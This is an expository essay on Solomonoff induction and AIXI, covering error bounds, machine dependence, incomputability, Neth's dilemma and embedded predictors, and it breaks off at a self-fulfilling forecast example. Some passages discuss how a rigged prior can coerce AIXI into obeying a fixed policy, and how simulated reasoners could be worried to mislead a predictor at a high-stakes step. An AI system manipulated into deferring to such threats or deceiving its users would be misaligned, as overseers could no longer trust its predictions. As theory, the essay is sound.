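# Solomonoff induction: how it can fail, and whether to repair its prior or replace it

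## What Solomonoff induction is and what its theorems guarantee

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting what comes next in a sequence of observations. It treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data, gives shorter programs more weight, drops those whose output contradicts the observations so far, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. No computer can carry it out exactly, and its predictions depend partly on which machine runs the programs. Researchers study it anyway, partly as a standard for judging practical methods and partly because they can prove strong theorems about it. The theorems limit the method's total error over all time but do not determine when the errors occur, and much of the criticism of the method starts from this limitation.

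Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory (the study of information as program length), published the idea in a two-part paper in 1964. He concedes in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that the paper contains few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the formal framework around 1970, and in 1978 Solomonoff published the bound on total error that remains the main argument for the method. Marcus Hutter later combined the same prior with decision theory to define AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

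### Programs as hypotheses

The task is sequence prediction. A predictor sees a string of symbols (bits, for simplicity), states a probability for each possible next bit, sees which one arrives, and repeats. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that one can recast any problem of inductive inference, including classification and curve-fitting, as sequence prediction.

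The hypotheses are programs for a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The usual choice is a machine that reads its program from left to right and writes output as it goes, never erasing what it has written. Now let a fair coin decide every bit of the program. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A given program of length L comes up with probability 2^-L, so

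M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal for x if cutting bits off its end would stop it from producing x. Including only minimal programs prevents double counting, since otherwise every working program would count again with each string of junk added to its end. It also keeps the sum from exceeding 1, because no minimal program for x is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025) gives the standard proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Each program corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with that program. A program of L bits has an interval of length 2^-L, and the intervals never overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1.

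The preference for short programs follows from the coin flips alone. Rathmanner and Hutter start from all programs of some very large length, each equally likely. A ten-bit program, padded to that length with arbitrary bits, accounts for many of these. A twenty-bit program accounts for about a thousandth as many, because ten fewer bits are free to vary.

To predict, divide. Having seen x, the probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), where xb is x with b added at the end. Take the string 0101 and a toy machine on which only three minimal programs produce it (a real universal machine has infinitely many):

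| Program | Length | Weight | What follows 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 5 bits | 16/512 | 0, then 1, then 0, and so on |
| Print 0101, then copy the rest of the input | 8 bits | 2/512 | A random bit each time |
| Print 0101 and stop | 9 bits | 1/512 | Nothing |

The weights add up to M(0101) = 19/512. All of the first program's weight and half of the second's go to 01010, so M(01010) = 17/512, while M(01011) = 1/512. The next bit is therefore 0 with probability 17/19, or about 89%, and 1 with probability 1/19, or about 5%. The remaining 1/19 is the stopping program's share of the weight. If the next bit is 0, the stopping program drops out, the copying program loses half its weight, and the probability that the pattern continues, now with a 1, rises to 16.5/17, or about 97%.

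The copying program is a fixed piece of code, but because the coin supplies the rest of its input it works as the hypothesis that all later bits are random. In this way probabilistic hypotheses enter a sum that looked entirely deterministic, and one can rewrite the whole sum in terms of them:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-K(ν) × ν(x) over all hypotheses ν,

where ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to the string x. K is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For a hypothesis, it is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the hypothesis. A million 1s in a row have low complexity, and so does the sequence made of every 74th binary digit of π, although no person would recognise the pattern. By contrast, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*,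 put the complexity of a purely random 512-by-512 colour image at about 6.3 million bits, its full uncompressed size.

The hypotheses in this mixture are the *lower semicomputable* distributions. For each one, some program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the estimates are. These distributions may leak probability, as the toy program that stops does, so they are called semimeasures. They include every computable probability distribution.

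The two expressions for M agree up to a constant factor, and they can be made exactly equal. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents a theorem that the prior from any universal machine is a mixture of this kind for some computable choice of weights, and that every such mixture is the prior from some universal machine. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, obtains an exact equality by giving each hypothesis the probability that random bits begin with any encoding of it. A hypothesis can then get its weight from one short program or from a very large number of longer ones. The results below depend only on the total weight.

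Written as a mixture, the method is ordinary Bayesian updating. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, and updating multiplies that weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to the observed data. The next prediction is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions under the updated weights.

### The error bound

Suppose that the data come from some computable distribution μ. M is a sum of terms none of which is negative, and one of the terms is 2^-K(μ) × μ(x). Throw the others away and what is left is an inequality, known as dominance:

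M(x) ≥ 2^-K(μ) × μ(x) for every string x.

(For the version of M defined by programs, this holds up to a constant factor.) However long the string grows, M gives it at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true distribution gives it.

Nearly everything else follows from this line. Score a predictor by log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, a probability of 1/1024 costs 10 bits, and a correct certainty costs nothing. Since the successive probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole string, the losses add, and M's total loss on x is -log2 M(x). A predictor who knew μ from the start would lose -log2 μ(x). Subtract the second from the first and apply dominance:

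extra loss of M = log2 [μ(x)/M(x)] ≤ K(μ).

So M's total extra loss from not knowing the true distribution is at most about K(μ) bits, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg states the result in a more general form, in which a hypothesis with prior weight w gives a bound of log2(1/w) bits, and the bound holds on every individual sequence rather than only on average. Here μ can be any computable predictor, whether or not it generated the data, and M's total loss will exceed μ's by at most that many bits. This generality is useful because, as Sterkenburg remarks, the assumption that nature is computable is hard to evaluate.

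Convergence does need the assumption about the source. The first case is a sequence that a program determines completely. The true distribution then has zero loss, so M's total loss is at most K(μ) bits. At each step, the probability that M gives to anything other than the correct next bit is at most its loss measured in natural logarithms, so these probabilities add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ). Because their sum is finite, they must shrink towards zero, and the probability M gives to the correct bit approaches 1. For a source of complexity 1,000, M can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times in an endless sequence, since each such prediction adds at least 1 bit to its loss.

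When μ is itself probabilistic, the bound applies to the gap between M's probabilities and the true ones. As Chernov and colleagues state it, the expected sum of the squared gaps, taken over all possible next symbols and all time steps, is at most K(μ) × ln 2. M's predictions therefore converge to those of μ with probability 1. They may keep oscillating around the right values on some sequences, even ones that are random in the usual algorithmic sense (Martin-Löf random), but the probability of encountering such a sequence is zero. Rathmanner and Hutter add that convergence extends beyond the next symbol to events arbitrarily far in the future, again with probability 1.

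As guarantees for a learner that starts out knowing nothing, these are remarkably strong.

### What the bound leaves open

A bound on the total error gives little information about the error of any one prediction. For simpler kinds of data, such as repeated independent draws from one fixed distribution, a statistician can say how accurate a prediction will be after n observations, and the typical error shrinks like 1/√n. Chernov and colleagues write that the universality of M rules out useful bounds of this kind on the error at a particular time. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise note that bounds on the total error do not constrain the nth prediction itself.

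When the data are deterministic, the probability of error at any single step n is at most C × 2^-K(n), where C depends on the complexity of the source and not on n. For a very simple source, C is small and the bound is informative. After n 1s in a row, M gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^-K(n). This probability does not fall steadily as n grows, because K(n) dips whenever n has a short description. For example, M gives a higher probability to the run breaking after exactly 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this behavior on the ground that simple numbers matter more often in the world, and the peaks in probability are tiny in any case. For a complex source, C can be so large that the bound allows almost any probability of error at a given step.

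A case with two hypotheses shows how much it permits. Suppose the intended hypothesis, which describes the process actually producing the data as the user understands it, has a prior weight of 2^-1000, and a rival has a weight of 2^-970. Both predict every bit with certainty, and they agree with each other and with the data until some decisive step, where their predictions differ. Suppose also that by then all other hypotheses have been ruled out or have too little weight left to matter.

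Before the decisive step, the rival and the intended hypothesis both give probability 1 to everything that happens, so updating leaves the ratio of their weights at 2^-970 to 2^-1000, however many observations they agree on. At the decisive step, the predictor therefore favors the rival's prediction at odds of 2^30 to 1, a little over a billion to one. That prediction is wrong, and the predictor loses 30 bits because M gave the true bit a probability of about 2^-30. The rival's weight then drops to zero, and the predictor follows the intended hypothesis without error from then on.

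No theorem has failed. The bound allows a total extra loss of 1,000 bits, and this error used up 30 of them. Just before the decisive step, M had given the record a probability of about 2^-970, so its losses up to then came to 970 bits. That was 30 fewer than if the intended hypothesis alone had contributed to that probability, and the error at the decisive step cancelled this saving. Convergence also holds, since the predictor is right at every later step. It would still hold if the decisive step came in the hundredth year of flawless prediction, because the theorem sets no date by which the last large error must occur. There could also be more than one such error, since a bound of 1,000 bits leaves room for up to 33 of this size.

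A long record often shrinks the allowance, and Chernov and colleagues proved a bound on future loss that makes this precise. After the predictor has seen a record x of length n, its remaining extra loss is at most about K(μ|x) + K(n) bits, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ given x. Their example is a sequence that repeats one random image forever. The original bound allows millions of bits of loss, but once the image has appeared, the new bound allows only a small constant, because a program that is given the image needs only the instruction to repeat it. A long record does not help in the case of the two hypotheses, because it does not reveal which of them is right. A loss of 30 bits does follow there, so a correct bound on future loss cannot fall below about 30 bits, however long the record is.

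Log loss depends only on the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome, not on the consequences of an error. The loss is thirty bits whether the decisive bit concerned tomorrow's weather or an action that nobody can undo. Chernov and colleagues extend the guarantees to a user who acts on the predictions, but only for losses between 0 and 1 at every step, which limits in advance how much any single step can matter. When the stakes are roughly even across steps and the sequence goes on, a cap on the total loss is close to what a user wants. But if almost everything depends on one prediction, the user needs a guarantee about that prediction, because eliminating the rival afterwards is of little use.

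The example assumes that the false hypothesis has more weight than the intended one, but the obvious way to build a false hypothesis doesn't achieve this. Copying the intended hypothesis and adding an exception at step n normally makes the program about K(n) bits longer, because it must specify when to deviate. Such copies have less weight than the original, so they have little effect on the predictor's output. To gain a 30-bit advantage, a false hypothesis must reproduce the entire past record with a shorter program and still be wrong at the step that matters. The candidates that worry critics most are programs that compute a world containing reasoners, who work out what the data will be and decide when to depart from it.

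## The choice of machine and the limits of computability

The choice of machine can give a false hypothesis a 30-bit advantage, even if the hypothesis contains no reasoner. A hypothesis's weight depends on the length of its program, which depends on the machine, and thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary program text. Whoever chooses the machine can therefore reverse the odds in the example of the two hypotheses. Nobody can compute M's predictions, whichever machine they choose, and this is a second difficulty. Defenders of the method have an answer to each difficulty, but the two answers are hard to hold at once.

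### The invariance theorem and its constant

Let U and V be two universal machines. Since V can run any program, it can run an interpreter for U, which takes some number of bits, c. Put the interpreter in front of any program for U, and the result is a program for V with the same output and c more bits. So for every string x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c, and M_V(x) ≥ 2^-c × M_U(x).

An interpreter in the other direction gives the same inequalities with U and V exchanged, usually with a different constant. This is the invariance theorem. It implies that a predictor using V has a total log loss at most c bits higher than one using U on any sequence. The constant depends on the two machines but not on the data.

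But c has no upper limit. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. For a string x of a million random bits, one such machine, V, starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 1, V prints x. If it is 0, V runs the rest of its input as a program for U. V is therefore universal, and every program for U is only one bit longer on V. Yet V gives x a probability of at least 1/2, while an ordinary machine gives it roughly 2^-1,000,000. The interpreter for U on V is one bit long, and the interpreter for V on U is about a million bits long.

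The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on what one fixes first. Sterkenburg explains that for two fixed machines, the complexity per symbol on one approaches that on the other as a sequence grows, but if one fixes the sequence first and then chooses the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. The same constant limits learned imitations of the method. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on data from one machine's prior and tested on data from another's. The guarantee keeps its form, but if the complexities differ by at most c bits, the two priors' weights for a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about 10^60 for a modest c of 100.

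Simplicity alone therefore cannot settle what to expect after a run of zeros. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts "natural" machines, on which "all zeros" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones", with "gruesome" machines, on which the reverse is true. The name alludes to Nelson Goodman's invented colour word *grue*, which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and which of the two is simpler depends on which words are basic in the language.

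Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate, and a user can speed this up by putting background knowledge, even all of science, before the data. This is a good answer when the background knowledge helps distinguish the hypotheses in question. But if two hypotheses agree on all of science and on the data so far, the choice of machine determines which one is favored until the step at which they differ.

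### The search for a natural machine

The obvious remedy is to exclude rigged machines. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest counting a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone accepts. They concede that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular. They would accept any intuitively reasonable reference, arguing that the complexities will be about the same. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) nevertheless ranks formally identifying natural machines as the field's most important open problem and probably its hardest.

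In 2010, Markus Müller tried to remove the choice of machine. He let universal machines simulate one another, with probabilities set by the lengths of the interpreters, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but none exists. Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a prior over all universal machines yields the same class of priors as single machines do, so one still has to choose the weights on the machines.

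Two other recent defences require less. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that stands out enough for everyone to settle on it. They could still write programs in their preferred languages, with the interpreters counted as part of their background information. Such a convention makes results comparable, but people can agree on a machine that favors false hypotheses. *Realism about the external world* (2026) instead accepts only the theory's predictions that hold on every universal machine, such as the prediction that after enough 1s, another 1 is almost certain. This removes the arbitrariness, but the theory no longer determines how many 1s are enough, which a user who has to act after a particular number of observations needs to know.

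Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, adds an argument against requiring the ideal language, which would have short words for the categories into which nature really divides. Finding those categories is one of the main purposes of inquiry and largely an empirical matter, so if rationality required a prior that already reflected them, we would have to do much of the work before starting. Scientists also cannot simply use the current language of their field, since a scientific revolution often consists of introducing a language in which the world is simpler to describe. Some constraint on the language is still necessary, because if only fairies had short descriptions, the prior would favor fairies.

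Pruss proposes a language suited to human beings as communicators. He defends it partly by saying that human nature may require some trust in itself, and partly by appealing to a good God who loves the truth. The negative argument depends on neither defense. If that argument is right, any choice of a natural machine will depend at least partly on experience or human interests.

### A prior that makes an agent obey

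A bad machine causes a finite amount of extra loss for a pure predictor, but it can do permanent damage to AIXI, the agent that uses the same kind of prior to choose actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by constructing a "dogmatic prior", which makes AIXI follow almost any given rule of behavior by assigning high probability to severe punishment for deviating from it.

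The construction relies on the fact that any single admissible environment can be mixed into a universal prior ξ, now over environments that respond to actions. The result is still a universal prior, however much weight the added environment gets, as long as ξ keeps some positive share. It corresponds to a legitimate choice of machine, like the earlier machine with the million-bit string.

Now choose any computable policy π, that is, any computable rule for picking the next action, and a small number ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is its expected future reward suitably scaled. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, ν gives reward 0, and it does so for ever after. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". The dogmatic prior is

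ξ' = 1/2 × ν + ε/2 × ξ.

ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent observes while it obeys π. Updating on these observations therefore never changes their relative weights, which stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell.

If the agent keeps obeying at a given step, its expected reward is the one ξ predicts for π. If it disobeys, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Obeying is therefore the only optimal action whenever the expected reward from π exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent will follow almost any policy, because it disobeys only if it expects about a hundredth of the maximum reward or less from obeying. As long as it obeys, it never tests the threat, so it never learns that the threat was empty.

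Leike and Hutter use this to show that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on a standard formal measure of intelligence (expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior). With a suitable prior, the policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. They conclude that the theory of AIXI is relative to the choice of machine. An agent that deliberately explores can escape the trap, but only by taking actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward.

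Leike and Hutter's figures suggest that requiring short interpreters would not exclude dogmatic machines. Running the good machine on the dogmatic one takes at most about log2(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine on the good one takes roughly as many extra bits as the combined complexity of the good machine, π and ε. For a simple policy π, such as doing nothing, that number need not be large.

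None of this carries over directly to Solomonoff induction. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so every hypothesis with a definite forecast is tested, and a false threat cannot prevent the test. Changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence only by a constant. The mixing trick can still give a false hypothesis enough weight to cause one serious error, as in the example of the two hypotheses. Leike and Hutter point out that if the machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m errors in the first m predictions.

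The contrast is sharpest when the agent's task is prediction. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each correct bit and 0 for each wrong one, and let π be a policy that gets exactly every third bit right. Under the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI succeeds at prediction if it looks only one step ahead, because the threat of hell doesn't deter an agent that ignores later rewards.

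### Putnam's diagonal argument

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the predictions would still be incomputable. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that this is not merely a result of how Solomonoff defined them. Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction, but his argument applies to any method that a computer could carry out.

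Let p be any computable predictor. Build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, run p on the bits so far, see which next bit it considers no more likely than the other, and write that bit down. (If p's probabilities can only be approximated, a bit whose probability is certainly below 0.6 will do.) Laplace's rule of succession makes a good victim. After s ones in n observations, it gives the next 1 a probability of (s+1)/(n+2). If ties go to 0, the construction runs as follows:

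| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Bit written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is the endlessly alternating sequence 01010..., an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never predicts better than a coin toss would.

Any computable predictor p gives each bit of its own diagonal sequence a probability of at most 1/2. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit at every step, and its total loss grows without limit. The sequence is computable because one can generate it by running p and writing down the bit to which p assigns the lower probability at each step. Some other computable predictor therefore gets every bit right. So no computable predictor converges to the truth on all computable sequences, and none keeps its loss within a constant of every other computable predictor's loss.

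M predicts these sequences well. The program for p's diagonal sequence is only slightly longer than the program for p, so M's total loss on it is at most about K(p) bits, while p's loss is infinite. The argument does not apply to M, but only because M is not computable. M's own diagonal sequence is not computable either, so it lies outside the class on which M is guaranteed to succeed.

### Two requirements that conflict

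Sterkenburg turns this into a test for any supposedly universal method. The method must be reliable on every computable source of data, or at least do about as well as every computable predictor, and it must itself be computable. Putnam's argument shows that no method meets both requirements.

Solomonoff and Levin's work seems to offer a way around this. Sterkenburg explains the strategy by analogy with ordinary computable functions. The computable functions that return an answer for every input cannot be computably listed, because one could use any such list to compute a new function that differs from every entry on some input. If one also admits programs that sometimes run forever, a complete list exists, because the new function may have no value at the input where it was supposed to differ. Similarly, one can enlarge the class of computable distributions to the lower semicomputable ones,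 which a program can approximate from below. This larger class contains M, which dominates every member. One could then relax the second requirement from computability to approximability from below and hope that M meets both requirements.

M can be approximated from below, but its predictions can't, because each prediction is a ratio, M(xb)/M(x). As the computation proceeds, the estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, so the estimate of the ratio can move either way. Sterkenburg proves by a diagonal construction that no other procedure can approximate the predictions from below. If a program could, we could use it to build a sequence by writing 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, then writing a 0, and repeating this forever. Each run of 1s must end, since continuing it forever would give a computable sequence, and M's predictions converge to the truth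 on every computable sequence. The sequence we build is also computable. But an estimate from below never exceeds the true value, so M gives a 1 probability greater than 1/2 each time a 0 arrives. This happens infinitely often, which contradicts M's convergence.

The remaining option is a procedure whose estimates eventually settle on the right prediction, although the next estimate may be no better than the last. Relaxing the requirement further does not help, because one or the other of the two diagonal constructions applies again at every level of the standard hierarchy of incomputability, even to predictors with an oracle that solves problems no computer can solve. Approximating M for a while and then stopping does not help either. Without a computable rule for when to stop, nobody can follow the procedure, and with one, the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies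 to it.

Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Every usable method has built-in assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and in a Bayesian method the prior contains them. M is universal only relative to a class of hypotheses, and even that requires it to be incomputable. He adds that anyone willing to accept incomputability could use a plain mixture of all computable distributions, which is equally incomputable and easier to interpret.

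He is also sceptical of two further uses of M. One is to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The convergence theorem rests on dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. Feeding the machine random bits that do not come from a fair coin can produce exactly the same family of priors, and then the link between short programs and high probability disappears. This seems right about what the theorem proves. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so all but finitely many hypotheses must have very little weight, but the theorem does not require the low-weight hypotheses to be the ones a person would call complex. A preference for simplicity may still be wise for other reasons, and it does determine how large the bound is for a given source.

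The other use is as an ideal for machine learning. Rathmanner and Hutter, following Solomonoff, call M a "gold standard". They compare it to perfect play in chess, which a complete search of the game would find. No computer will finish that search, but a computer that approximated it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They suggest that an ideal that would take too long to compute differs little in practice from one that is incomputable.

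Sterkenburg objects that for any computable learning method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation so that the method counts as an approximation to M. Calling a method an approximation to M therefore gives no information about it. The advice to approximate M doesn't specify which M to approximate or which approximations are better in the short run, and every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made M attractive. He applies this objection to work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who found that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm rates as simple. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting as a fact about those networks but doubts that a comparison with M explains why they learn well. The chess analogy fails here because perfect play is the same for everyone who knows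 the rules, whereas each universal machine defines a different ideal predictor.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders usually meet the two difficulties separately. To the charge that the prior is arbitrary, they reply that different priors converge. To the charge that it is incomputable, they reply that one can approximate it. Neth argues that the second reply destroys the first. His argument runs as follows:

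1. Different universal machines give different priors, which can disagree about the next observation after any finite record.
2. Any two of these priors dominate each other, by the invariance theorem. It follows that they agree on which events have probability zero, and a classic theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees that their predictions converge with probability 1. (Neth first rescales the priors so that they leak no probability.)
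3. None of these priors is computable, so a person or machine that has to make predictions must use a computable approximation.
4. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
5. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences. In that case the condition for the convergence theorem fails, and nothing guarantees that they will ever agree.

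Two simple priors illustrate the last step. The first treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Its diagonal sequence, with ties going to 0, is an endless run of zeros, to which it gives probability zero. The second divides its weight equally between the fair coin and "all zeros". After ten zeros, the second gives another zero a probability of about 99.95%, while the first still gives it 50%. Further zeros widen their disagreement about the long run. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises this. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

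A defender who wants convergence must therefore keep the incomputable prior, which nobody can use. If they use an approximation instead, their initial choice of machine and approximation method may matter for ever. One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but only by assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, which is the kind of assumption the method was meant to avoid.

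Neth considers the reply that a defender could make, that the incomputable prior represents what they really believe and approximations are only tools for calculating it. He grants that this would work if anyone could have such a prior, but he finds it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one. He leaves open what it takes to have a prior at all.

The argument removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that sensible approximations will diverge on the data people meet. Laplace's rule fails on a trivial pattern because it is a very limited predictor. For a predictor that recognises a wide range of patterns, the obvious way to produce the diagonal sequence is to run the predictor at every step and output the opposite of its prediction. The program is short, but it takes at least as much computation as the predictor. A method could therefore fail Putnam's test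 and still succeed on every source that takes little enough computation, which is the aim of resource-bounded versions of the prior. Relying on such a method assumes that real data come from sources of this kind, which is a substantive assumption about the world but perhaps a reasonable one. Neth notes that this is not a new problem for Bayesians who regard a prior as a personal starting point, since they never expected agreement without shared assumptions.

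## A predictor that assumes it stands outside the world

Solomonoff's theorems concern a predictor that is not part of what it predicts. The source sends it bits, and nothing else passes between them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only by pressing buttons. A real predictor is an *embedded predictor*, meaning it is part of the world it predicts. Its hardware can overheat or lose power, and people act on its predictions.

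Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, calls a reasoner Cartesian if it treats itself as separate from the physical universe, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body could each exist without the other. A Cartesian reasoner assumes that the world can affect it only by sending it data. But a volcano harms a robot by destroying it, not by feeding bad data to its sensors. Bensinger argues that a Cartesian reasoner has no hypothesis in which its own reasoning stops or changes, so it cannot foresee what a volcano, or a pill that erased its memories, would do to it.

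In the comments on the essay, a reader called V_V replied that an agent can represent its destruction as a state of the world in which it can never again achieve its goals. V_V added that people also start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and injuries affect thinking. This reply has some merit, because programs in Solomonoff's class can compute a world that contains a robot and a camera that goes dark when the robot falls into lava. But no program in the class can change the procedure that weighs the programs, which is outside all of them and continues regardless of what they compute.

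### Bridge rules and their cost

A program that computes a whole physical world does not yet predict anything. It must also pick out the predictor's observations from everything else in that world. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes this exact. One program, q, computes the universe as a single long string u, which might be the data file of a 3D film of all history. A second program, s, reads u and prints the observations o:

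U(q) = u, and U(s, u) = o.

The program s is the *bridge rule*. It fixes where and when in the universe the observations occur, which way the sensors point, and how physical states become bits. Since q contains the laws and the starting conditions, the length of the whole hypothesis is

laws + starting conditions + bridge rule,

apart from a few bits to join the parts. An extra bit in any of the three halves the hypothesis's weight.

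Bensinger objects that Solomonoff-style reasoners have only one bridge rule, under which an output of 0 from the environment counts as an observation of 0. This is the only rule connecting the programs to the predictor, but each program can contain a more complicated one. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asks how the method applies to human perceptions, which do not arrive as strings of symbols. Hutter avoids the question by replacing the human observer with a video camera.

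If the length of the bridge rule didn't count, the top-ranked theory of everything would be worthless. A very short program can print the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless row. Every finite string occurs somewhere in that row, including a complete record of our universe. But the bridge rule has to give the address of the data in the row, and that address is about as long as the data itself, so the full hypothesis is no shorter than a plain list of the data.

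For ordinary physics, Hutter considers the extra information needed to locate an observer tiny. He estimates that about 75 bits pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 more pick out one person among seven billion. The total is 111 bits, while he roughly guesses that the laws of physics take about 16,000 bits even on a favorable reading.

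This count leaves out the code that the bridge rule needs to recognise a star, a planet and a person in the raw state of the universe. Hutter mentions coordinates as a somewhat longer alternative. Specifying a point in the observable universe to within a micrometre and a moment in its history to within a microsecond takes roughly 400 bits. The rule must then specify how the matter at that point encodes a bit.

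Even 400 bits may be little compared with the laws of physics, but the odds between two hypotheses depend only on the difference in their lengths. The lengths below are invented, and small enough to match the earlier example of the two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Laws | Starting conditions | Bridge rule | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our world, read at the user's camera (intended) | 400 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
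| Our world, read at an archive that holds a copy of the footage | 400 | 100 | 480 | 980 |
| Another world, with the same record in an easily described place | 500 | 150 | 320 | 970 |
| The row of all binary numbers, for a record of one megabyte | 50 | 0 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,050 |

The first two hypotheses compute the same world, so they need the same number of bits for its laws and starting conditions. The archive's address is 20 bits shorter, which gives the archive hypothesis an advantage of about a million to one over the intended one. Its predictions go wrong when the stored copy ends and the rule reads whatever the archive holds next. The third hypothesis needs 150 more bits than the intended one for its laws and starting conditions, but its bridge rule is 180 bits shorter. This gives it the same 30-bit advantage as the rival in the earlier example, although its physics is more complicated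 than ours.

Another world is very unlikely to contain a long record of our observations unless something in that world predicted them. Critics argue that agents there could predict them and put the data where a short rule is enough to locate it.

### The inductor is missing from its own hypothesis class

No hypothesis can compute a world that contains a working Solomonoff inductor. Suppose a program did, and the inductor in that world displayed its forecasts on a screen. Anyone could then get the inductor's predictions by running the program and reading the screen. But no computer can produce those predictions, so no such program exists, and this world gets no weight. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the missing property *realizability*, meaning the true world is among the hypotheses and has positive weight. Game theorists call it a grain of truth.

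A larger class does not obviously help. Dai considers a class that contains everything some rich formal logic can describe, and imagines an alien who claims to have a device that decides whether any statement in that logic is true. Alfred Tarski proved that such a logic cannot define truth for its own statements, so it cannot describe the device. The enlarged method therefore gives the device probability zero, though a person would give the alien's claim some small chance.

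Dai's second argument adapts Berry's paradox. For any probability distribution over numbers, the phrase "the smallest number with a probability below some tiny threshold" describes a number in a few words, so a prior that favors simplicity should assign that number a higher probability. Commenters replied that such a description shouldn't count because nobody can compute the number from it. Dai answered that some unknown physics might make it possible to build a machine that finds the number.

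Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that the mismatch also affects ordinary computers. It therefore remains even if physics is computable, in which case nobody will ever build Dai's device or a true Solomonoff inductor. An inductor limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps between observations needs more than t steps per observation to run them all. The world that contains it needs at least as many, so the inductor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

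Predictions can still be accurate despite this omission, because a hypothesis only has to reproduce the observations. For example, an inductor sealed in a box with a telescope might see a computable sequence of stars, which a simple program could predict without computing the box. The bound on M's total loss also still holds, as *Embedded Agency* notes, but the existing proofs that AIXI's actions are optimal require realizability.

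### When a forecast changes the outcome

The box matters because it prevents the forecasts from affecting the stars. Suppose instead that each month a predictor publishes the probability of a fuel shortage. If the figure is above one half, drivers rush to fill their tanks and the pumps run dry. Otherwise, there is plenty of fuel.

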